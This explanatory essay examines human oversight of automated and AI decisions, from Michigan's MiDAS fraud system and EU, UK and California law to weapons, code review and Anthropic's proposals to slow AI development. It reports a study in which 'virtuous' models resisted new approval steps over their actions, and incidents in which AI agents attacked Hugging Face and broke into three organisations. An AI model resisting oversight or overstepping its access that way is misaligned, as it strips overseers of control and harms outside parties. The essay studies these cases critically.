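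The number of cases would not have prevented the agency from having a person review each one. It made about 67,700 fraud findings in 22 months, including those that people appealed. At two hours per finding, reviewing them all would have taken 56 investigators, assuming each worked 1,320 productive hours a year.

Appeals helped very few people. Claimants appealed 4,955 of the findings, or 7%. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. The later review also reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed, so the people who appealed were not the only ones with good cases. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about one in ten of the wrongful findings.

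The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they couldn't appeal in time. Some learned of the accusation more than a year later and asked the agency to reopen their cases. Gray told WDET in October 2017 that the agency was still contesting all of these cases.

In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement that stopped the agency from collecting money until its staff had reviewed each case individually (Associated Press, 2017). The agency refunded about $21 million. A separate lawsuit ended in a $20 million settlement, for which people had waited nearly nine years (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). A new state law forbids the agency to find fraud without human verification (AI Incident Database). Given the 44% figure, this verification will probably help only if the person also checks how the computer arrived at its numbers.

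### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act wouldn't have required Michigan to have someone approve each finding. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the Act's main rule on human oversight, as amended in July 2026. The rule requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as appropriate, providers must enable those people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

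A bank whose staff watch a lending system, and can override it, may therefore comply even if nobody looks at most refusals. Oversight must be in proportion to the risk, so a regulator could still expect more oversight for some decisions. But the article does not specify when a person has to decide.

The Act makes an exception for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Recital 73, an explanatory passage in the Act (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), adds that the two may work for different organisations and one may be the person operating the system. The second person adds little protection if both people compare the same blurred picture.

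The two-person check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom, as happened to the man whom police in Detroit wrongly arrested. The Act has a different safeguard for real-time identification by police in public places. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*, a court or an independent authority should authorise each use in advance, except in emergencies. This authorisation doesn't involve checking whether the police found the right person.

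Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used in areas such as credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

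The GDPR, which already applies, protects individuals more directly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

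An organisation may not be able to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to challenge the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA hadn't formally decided anything. Article 22 may therefore still apply when a bank employee makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

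In case C-817/19, decided in June 2022, the same court ruled on how European authorities screen airline passenger data. The authorities compare the data with databases and pre-set criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The court required staff to review every match individually, by non-automated means, before the authorities act against the passenger. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had found at least five out of six matches to be wrong. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human involvement, partly because staff might be unable to tell why a passenger had matched.

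In the passenger checks, human review may have kept at least five innocent travellers from coming under suspicion for every person who deserved a closer look. Reviewers were well placed to do this because the computer had already narrowed a huge number of passengers to a much smaller group, most of them innocent. Someone who expects most alarms to be false has little reason to approve them by habit. The figure doesn't show how many dangerous passengers the computer or the reviewers missed.

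### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but has since loosened the one on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make significant decisions by purely automated means in most circumstances, as long as they tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A decision counts as purely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it, even if someone gives it token approval.

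The change makes protection depend more on people objecting. That may work well for a customer who is refused immediately and sees a clear explanation on the same screen, but it worked badly in Michigan for people who never saw the message.

California will require a person to be involved beforehand, but only in decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee also gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the data.

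The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example of a reviewer catching a mistake. Software identifies chronic absenteeism from an employee's timecards. A person then reads her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't discipline her based on the software's output. But the law allows reviewers to corroborate a decision with the same data the software used, and someone who only rereads the timecards will find the same absences and confirm the mistake.

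The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers may claim that the software was only one factor among several. To discourage this, the law makes employers prove that claim once someone has shown that they used an automated system for the decision. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $50, an employer who cared only about that penalty would save money by skipping the review whenever the chance of being caught was below 10%. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which makes skipping the review much riskier.

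This law doesn't cover hiring, so it still lets software reject an applicant without a person's involvement. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it would burden businesses "using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would have applied to virtually all employment decisions, including promotions and job assignments (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). The 2026 law expressly excludes spam filters. Another California law, AB 1979, forbids hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

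### The use of force

Decisions to use lethal force have the most severe and irreversible consequences, but sometimes leave the least time for review. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in remarks that appear in Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* that he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide to launch nuclear weapons, or that it shouldn't intercept incoming missiles when there are only moments to act. The hard cases lie in between, such as an aircraft that seems to be on its way to bomb a city.

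Suppose a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second. The crew has 67 seconds to respond, or about 13 seconds per missile if five arrive together. A missile's speed and course make it fairly easy to recognise, and waiting may kill everyone on board. An officer can decide in advance when to switch on the defence and in which direction it may fire, then watch it and interrupt it if necessary. This arrangement, called a human on the loop, still carries risk. In March 2003 a US Patriot air defence battery mistook a returning British Tornado for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

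Choosing which people or buildings to attack still needs a person every time. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A sensor may detect a tank but miss the family sheltering next to it. Whether destroying the tank is worth the danger to the family depends on the military situation at the time of the strike, which a commander who approved the mission six hours earlier couldn't have known.

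In a planned attack, a person usually has time to look at the target and can often reconsider a decision not to fire. The strongest objection to requiring a person's approval is that an enemy can jam the drone's radio link. Its operator then can't approve an attack, and a rule that the drone must hold fire gives the enemy an easy defence. Commanders might also argue that the alternative is to send soldiers. Yet jamming doesn't make the drone any better at recognising a civilian or someone trying to surrender. It may justify letting the drone finish an attack on a warship that a person has already identified, but it hardly justifies letting the drone search for people to kill.

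The person also has to examine each target before approving it. If an officer approves each one within a few seconds because a computer recommended it, automation bias is as likely as in a bank, and the consequences are worse. Suppose an army's software proposes 600 targets a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. The army then needs 34 reviewers, each working six productive hours a day. An organisation of that size can afford them, and if it can't, it can attack fewer targets.

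US policy doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts certain systems from that review, including human-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks whose scale or speed leaves little time to respond. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, so the phrase can cover both a person who selects every target and one who only decides where to send the weapon. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

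No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged governments to begin negotiating one at a UN weapons conference in Geneva in November 2026, with a one-year deadline. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

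A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. These rules would probably still allow missile defence, since its targets are objects. They would also avoid the need to define how much human control over each strike is enough, a question that could easily prevent a binding agreement.

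### Who may end individual review

Organisations are tempted to stop reviewing cases one by one because review is slow and expensive. Michigan's agency also stood to gain income. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year after MiDAS started. An agency with these incentives shouldn't decide for itself that its accusations no longer need a person.

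An email provider can reasonably make this choice for its spam filter, since users can check the spam folder and switch providers. Someone who needs unemployment benefits can't switch agencies, so a legislature or an independent regulator should make the choice for decisions like these, after seeing how many errors the system makes with and without reviewers, including errors in cases that nobody appealed. Lethal force is harder still, because the people a weapon may kill often live in another country and have no vote on how its army uses it. That is a strong argument for international rules, even if armies know more about their own weapons.

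The system should not have a vote on its own oversight either. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) presented AI models with planned interventions, such as a new approval step over their actions, and found that models trained to be "virtuous" agents resisted more than models trained to be subordinate. A model's objection may still contain useful information, for instance that approvals are delaying urgent payments, and people can check whether it is true.

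Permission to stop individual review should also expire, perhaps after two years, so the agency has to produce new evidence to keep it. If the benefit rules change before then, or errors rise among seasonal workers, staff should go back to deciding each case until the agency has tested the system again. That way, claimants don't have to prove that something has gone wrong one appeal at a time.

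## How much does human input slow AI development?

A benefits agency that retests its software whenever the benefit rules change will deploy new versions later. A delay of a few weeks rarely matters much to the agency, but an AI company may lose its lead to a competitor in that time. The company can then come to see the hours its staff spend reading code, choosing experiments or approving a release as wasted. How much time it would save without those hours depends on how much of the work people still do.

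### The limit on the total speed-up

Suppose a change to a program takes ten hours, eight for writing it and two for a colleague's review. An AI system then writes the code ten times as fast, in 48 minutes. The review still takes two hours, so the whole job takes 2.8 hours and is done only 3.6 times as fast as before.

In general, suppose people's work takes up a share *h* of the original time and stays as slow as before, while everything else becomes *s* times as fast. The total speed-up is then

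1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ *h* but never exceeds it. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If people's work took 20% of the original time, the job can become at most five times as fast:

| People's share of the original time | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times as fast | Limit |
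|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

In the example, review took 20% of the time at first and takes 71% once the AI writes the code. The reviewers work as fast as before, but a manager might conclude that they have become slow. Cutting the review to one hour would also make the whole job 5.6 times as fast, while a model that wrote the code instantly would make it only five times as fast. Faster AI therefore increases the pressure to review less carefully.

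The formula assumes that the review takes as long as before and that no other work happens during it. If the AI writes longer programs and the review grows to four hours, the job is only 2.1 times as fast. But an author can start the next change while waiting, and a company can add reviewers. The company's weekly output may then grow by more than the limit for a single change, if it has enough reviewers according to the staffing formula.

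Training an AI model also takes a lot of computing time, so people are not the only slow part of building one. Suppose people's work takes 20% of a project and computing that nobody can speed up takes 30%. If AI does the other half instantly, the project becomes twice as fast. Removing people's work as well would make it 3.3 times as fast as the original, which is a further gain but much smaller than the table suggests.

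Amdahl's law also leaves out the time review saves. Suppose a two-hour review catches half of all serious faults, and each fault that gets through takes 40 hours to repair. Review then saves time overall if more than 10% of changes contain a serious fault. This calculation counts only the company's own hours, so if the faults also harm customers, review is worthwhile at a lower fault rate.

### A company that set out to double its output

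In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the software) merged, or accepted, per engineer each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

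The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

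The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people who reviewed them rose only 1.5-fold, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled. The company let AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a substantive human review, which the researchers define as one that includes a written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%.

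These percentages hide how the amount of each kind of review changed. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, there were 3,100 at the end:

| | Of the first 1,000 | Of the later 3,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 390 | 650 |
| Human approval without a comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No human review | 110 | 990 |

People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. Silent approvals almost tripled, and the number of pull requests without any human review rose ninefold. Reviewers who suddenly have much more to read will probably read some of it less closely, although some silent approvals may come from reviewers who read a good change closely and had nothing to add.

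The numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much human review would have slowed the company. If it had kept its old mix of reviews, and each reviewer had handled as many as before, output could have grown only by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3.1, leaving later output about half as large.

That estimate is probably too high. The median reviewer commented on only about three pull requests a month, both before and after the change, so the company could perhaps have got more careful reviews by setting time aside for them. The company's target counted merged pull requests, which gave engineers a reason to write code instead of reviewing their colleagues' work.

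Careful review also became slower. Before the increase, one in ten pull requests with a substantive review took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the decision. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests together, the delay rose and then fell because more of them skipped careful review, not because human reviewers became faster.

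### What the reverts can't show

If less human review had let many more serious faults through, developers should have had to undo a larger share of changes. A pull request that undoes an earlier change is called a revert, and it usually means that the earlier change caused a problem. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The number of reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times its previous level, but total pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times on the same estimate.

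He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written code soon after the company merged it. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-written pull request than within a week of other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier overall. Together with the reverts, this is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

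It is much weaker evidence against slow damage. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. A fault that corrupts one customer record in 10,000 may stay hidden for months, especially if no person has read the code. The check on repairs covered at most two weeks and couldn't show whether a fix concerned the same part of the program. Developers may also have given AI the safer changes, which would make its code look better than it is.

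Some damage never leads to a revert. Code can work correctly but be so long or repetitive that later changes take more time, and engineers may gradually lose their understanding of it. If this made changes take 2% longer each month, few people would notice at first, but after two years a change would take about 60% longer, which would cancel out a 1.5-fold gain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers had no data on whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

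The company was also a favourable case, with no limit on its spending on AI tools and many new projects. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. A bank with thirty-year-old software might therefore gain less speed from AI and lose less by keeping its reviewers.

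### From written code to released software

Merged code is only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, to see how far the gains from AI reach. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much activity increased with autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone, all taken together:

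| Measure | Times as much as without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases (the finished versions users can install) rose by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes and managing releases.

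They express the strength of this bottleneck as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, and the estimate for AI output and human effort is 0.25. Suppose human effort has a weight *h* in one stage of production and stays constant while the AI's contribution becomes *x* times as large. With an elasticity of 0.25, output grows by a factor of

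1 ÷ ∛(*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *x*³)

With *h* at 20%, output can rise to at most ∛5, or about 1.7, times its original level, compared with five times under Amdahl's law. Doubling the AI's contribution already raises it to 1.5 times, so further increases add little. Under Amdahl's law, writing code faster always saves some time, but in this model extra code has almost no value once there is more than people can deal with.

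The elasticity depends on the model, though. Demirer and colleagues inferred the bottleneck from the pattern of gains and did not measure how long anyone waited for a reviewer. Developers may also have put more into each release, in which case 30% understates the gain. The study at He's company supports the bottleneck explanation because the queue for careful review got longer there.

People can also be a bottleneck after software is released. On most of the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025. But people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hasn't increased on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. Either way, the public would have lost less from slower development of these apps than one might expect from the amount of code written.

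### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Companies that build AI models use them for their own coding and research. Their figures on this use are self-reported, and they also sell the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

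In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees in Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold gain is possible only if the work that AI hasn't sped up took at most 25% of the original time. If the true gain was twofold, that share could have been as high as 50%.

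Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. Claude now reviews every proposed change before the company merges it. In a test on past code, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on Anthropic's chat website. The test doesn't show that the company could do without human reviewers, because it left out the bugs that people did catch.

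AI has also taken over parts of research. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

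People still seem to be better at many decisions about what to do next. Anthropic asked its models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A company that let the model make all these decisions would avoid some mistakes but lose many good choices.

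Anthropic estimates that setting the direction of research makes up less than 10% of the work. If it takes 5% of the original time, people could keep this task and research could still become up to 20 times as fast. At present, leaving the choice of goals to people slows research only a little. But if everything else became 100 times as fast, this task would take up 84% of the remaining time, and companies would have a much stronger reason to automate it too.

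### Slowing down on purpose

Until 2026, the main complaint about human involvement was that it took too long. That September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI development had become too fast for people (Amodei, 2026). His first reason is that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but he thinks more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic harm.

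Slowing AI development helps only if people use the extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers could hardly have studied such behaviour. Today's models can do both. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it making models behave as intended.

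Anthropic has since delayed its next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, describes voluntary steps and a proposal for legislation. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest phase of building a model, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the essay, adds that the delay is at least six weeks and that no incident prompted it. Anthropic wants to protect the new model better against theft and improve its behaviour, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

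Six weeks is enough time for some useful checks. For example, six outsiders working full time could review a safety case like DeepMind's in about three weeks. But it would take about nine six-week delays to gain the extra year that Amodei hopes for, and about 17 to gain two years.

Anthropic also held back further general releases until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. It had already released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that OpenAI also took steps to slow the development of advanced models, but that both companies kept releasing new ones. Both companies describe this as moderating the pace, which leaves them largely free to decide how much to slow down.

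### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period before a new model may help develop its successors, so that people have time to study it first. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using its most advanced new models this way, with an exception for safety work. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

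The waiting period would slow research by less than its length, because the company could keep using its previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 1.3 times as fast. In a 90-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 69 days with the new model, so it loses 21 days. If the new model would make research twice as fast, the company loses 45 days:

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
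|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 3 days | 21 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 81 days |

The rule would therefore slow development only slightly while models contribute little to the research, and more as they take it over. That seems sensible, since people need the most time to examine a model when it changes the most. But 14 days may be too short to find faults that appear only in long or unusual tasks, and a company would have to define "safety work" narrowly to keep the exception from undermining the rule.

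### Evaluators inside the company

A company could promise to wait and then quietly carry on. Amodei therefore wants AI companies to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to what employees have, so they can check what the company does during training as well as the finished model. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

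Six employees of METR, which had also investigated the Hugging Face attack, now use Anthropic's equipment and have office space there. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026), they can see roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

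Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is examining part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The companies choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to keep its access has a reason to soften criticism, as do the reviewers whom Canadian departments hire.

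The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but thinks the companies haven't fully kept their promise of employee-like access. He also doubts that required tests and audits will have much effect unless the law attaches consequences to them. An evaluator who finds a serious fault can publish it, but that alone doesn't stop a training run.

Evaluators also have limited review capacity. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a whole AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Reading the messages and files from the July incident alone would take about 583 hours, or about 16 days for all six people if each had six productive hours a day.

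But evaluators don't need to read everything. They can draw random samples, question staff and check a few important promises, such as whether the company really held a new model for 14 days. Six people can probably do that well, though they can't guarantee that nobody at the company has missed a dangerous fault. Krell is right that there should be more of them as the models become more capable.

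### Objections to slowing down

The most serious harm from slower AI development is that people wait longer for its benefits. Amodei feels this himself, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, as he believes, even a short delay could lead to many more deaths.

The size of that loss depends on how much of a cure's development relies on AI. A six-week delay in training a model postpones a treatment by at most six weeks, and by less if researchers would have been waiting for laboratory results anyway. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use. A dangerous mistake could delay the benefits for far longer, for example if it led governments to ban useful systems. Nobody can calculate precisely how the benefits of a delay compare with the harm, but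 six weeks of specific tests is easier to justify than an open-ended delay without a plan.

A delay can also put a company behind its competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. If only the more careful companies slow down, they may lose customers and influence over how the industry behaves.

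If all the companies waited six weeks, their relative positions would stay the same. A joint delay would require an agreement and a way to check that each company is keeping to it. Checking is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Evaluators inside each company could help, but only in countries whose governments and companies let them in.

The US and Chinese governments have shown little interest in slowing down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the first essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. It had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. He thinks these restrictions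 allow American companies to slow down without losing their lead, but they also make it harder to persuade China to slow down.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but expects companies to hold back new abilities from the public while research continues at the same speed. Holding back releases would protect the public from misuse but do little to prevent accidents inside the companies. Such accidents have happened during tests, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations.

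Other critics distrust the people who would enforce a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei has plans for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write rules that keep out new competitors. Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November, has a commercial interest in the outcome. A law could reduce both dangers by specifying in advance which test results justify a delay and letting companies challenge the decision in court.

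Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than slowing down, and have proposed a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. Yet in June, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would, his objection is mainly about enforcement. Otherwise, he needs to show that companies can build these systems safely, and Zvi finds no such argument in the essay.

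Congress has passed little legislation on any of this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when the Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, although the White House might resist a bill. Until then, a company can end its own delay at any time.

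## Can people judge systems whose work they no longer read?

Moving people from single decisions to design and assessment helps only if they know enough to do that work well. The manager who sets the bank's blocking score may have spent ten years as a fraud analyst, reading payments and phoning customers. Once the filter handles the payments, her successor may set the score without ever having investigated a fraud. Even if design matters most, good design depends on knowledge people gain from individual cases, which makes this objection hard to answer.

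### Bainbridge's operators

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that operators used to get from running the plant by hand. Those skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, even though lack of practice has left them with less.

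Even a highly motivated person can watch a display attentively for only about half an hour when little happens on it. An operator also can't check the decisions of a computer that decides faster and takes more into account than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

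She also mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. A bank could therefore automate its payment checks, see good results for ten years and credit the automation, when the results partly depended on analysts who had once done the checks by hand and were about to retire.

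Bainbridge's short paper is mostly argument, and it concerns people who may have to act within minutes. Someone who sets the score at which a system blocks payments has weeks to decide and can look things up, but she still needs to know what an ordinary payment looks like and how honest customers explain an odd one. Bainbridge thinks people learn this only by using their knowledge and finding out whether it worked.

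### Developers who learned with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still learn when AI helps with the work. They randomly assigned 52 software developers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, to two groups. Both groups had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. One group could use a chat assistant capable of writing correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

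The group with the assistant scored 17% lower than the group without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 100 experiments. The group with the assistant also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it. According to The Decoder, the group without the assistant ran into more errors specific to the Trio library, and the researchers think that solving those errors taught them how the library works.

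How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Those who left the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but scored 39%, while those who had it write the code and then asked questions about that code took 24 minutes and scored 86%. But the researchers sorted only 26 people into six patterns of use, so each score comes from a handful of developers. More curious people may also have asked more questions and learned more anyway.

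The experiment shows that people can complete a task with AI and learn less from the task. It doesn't show that anyone lost a skill, since the developers had never used Trio. The quiz came right after the task, so we don't know whether the gap would have closed after a month of ordinary work. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to review an agent's code, although reading code and finding errors are a large part of reviewing. Anthropic, where the researchers ran the trial, sells a coding agent, so it had little commercial reason to want this result.

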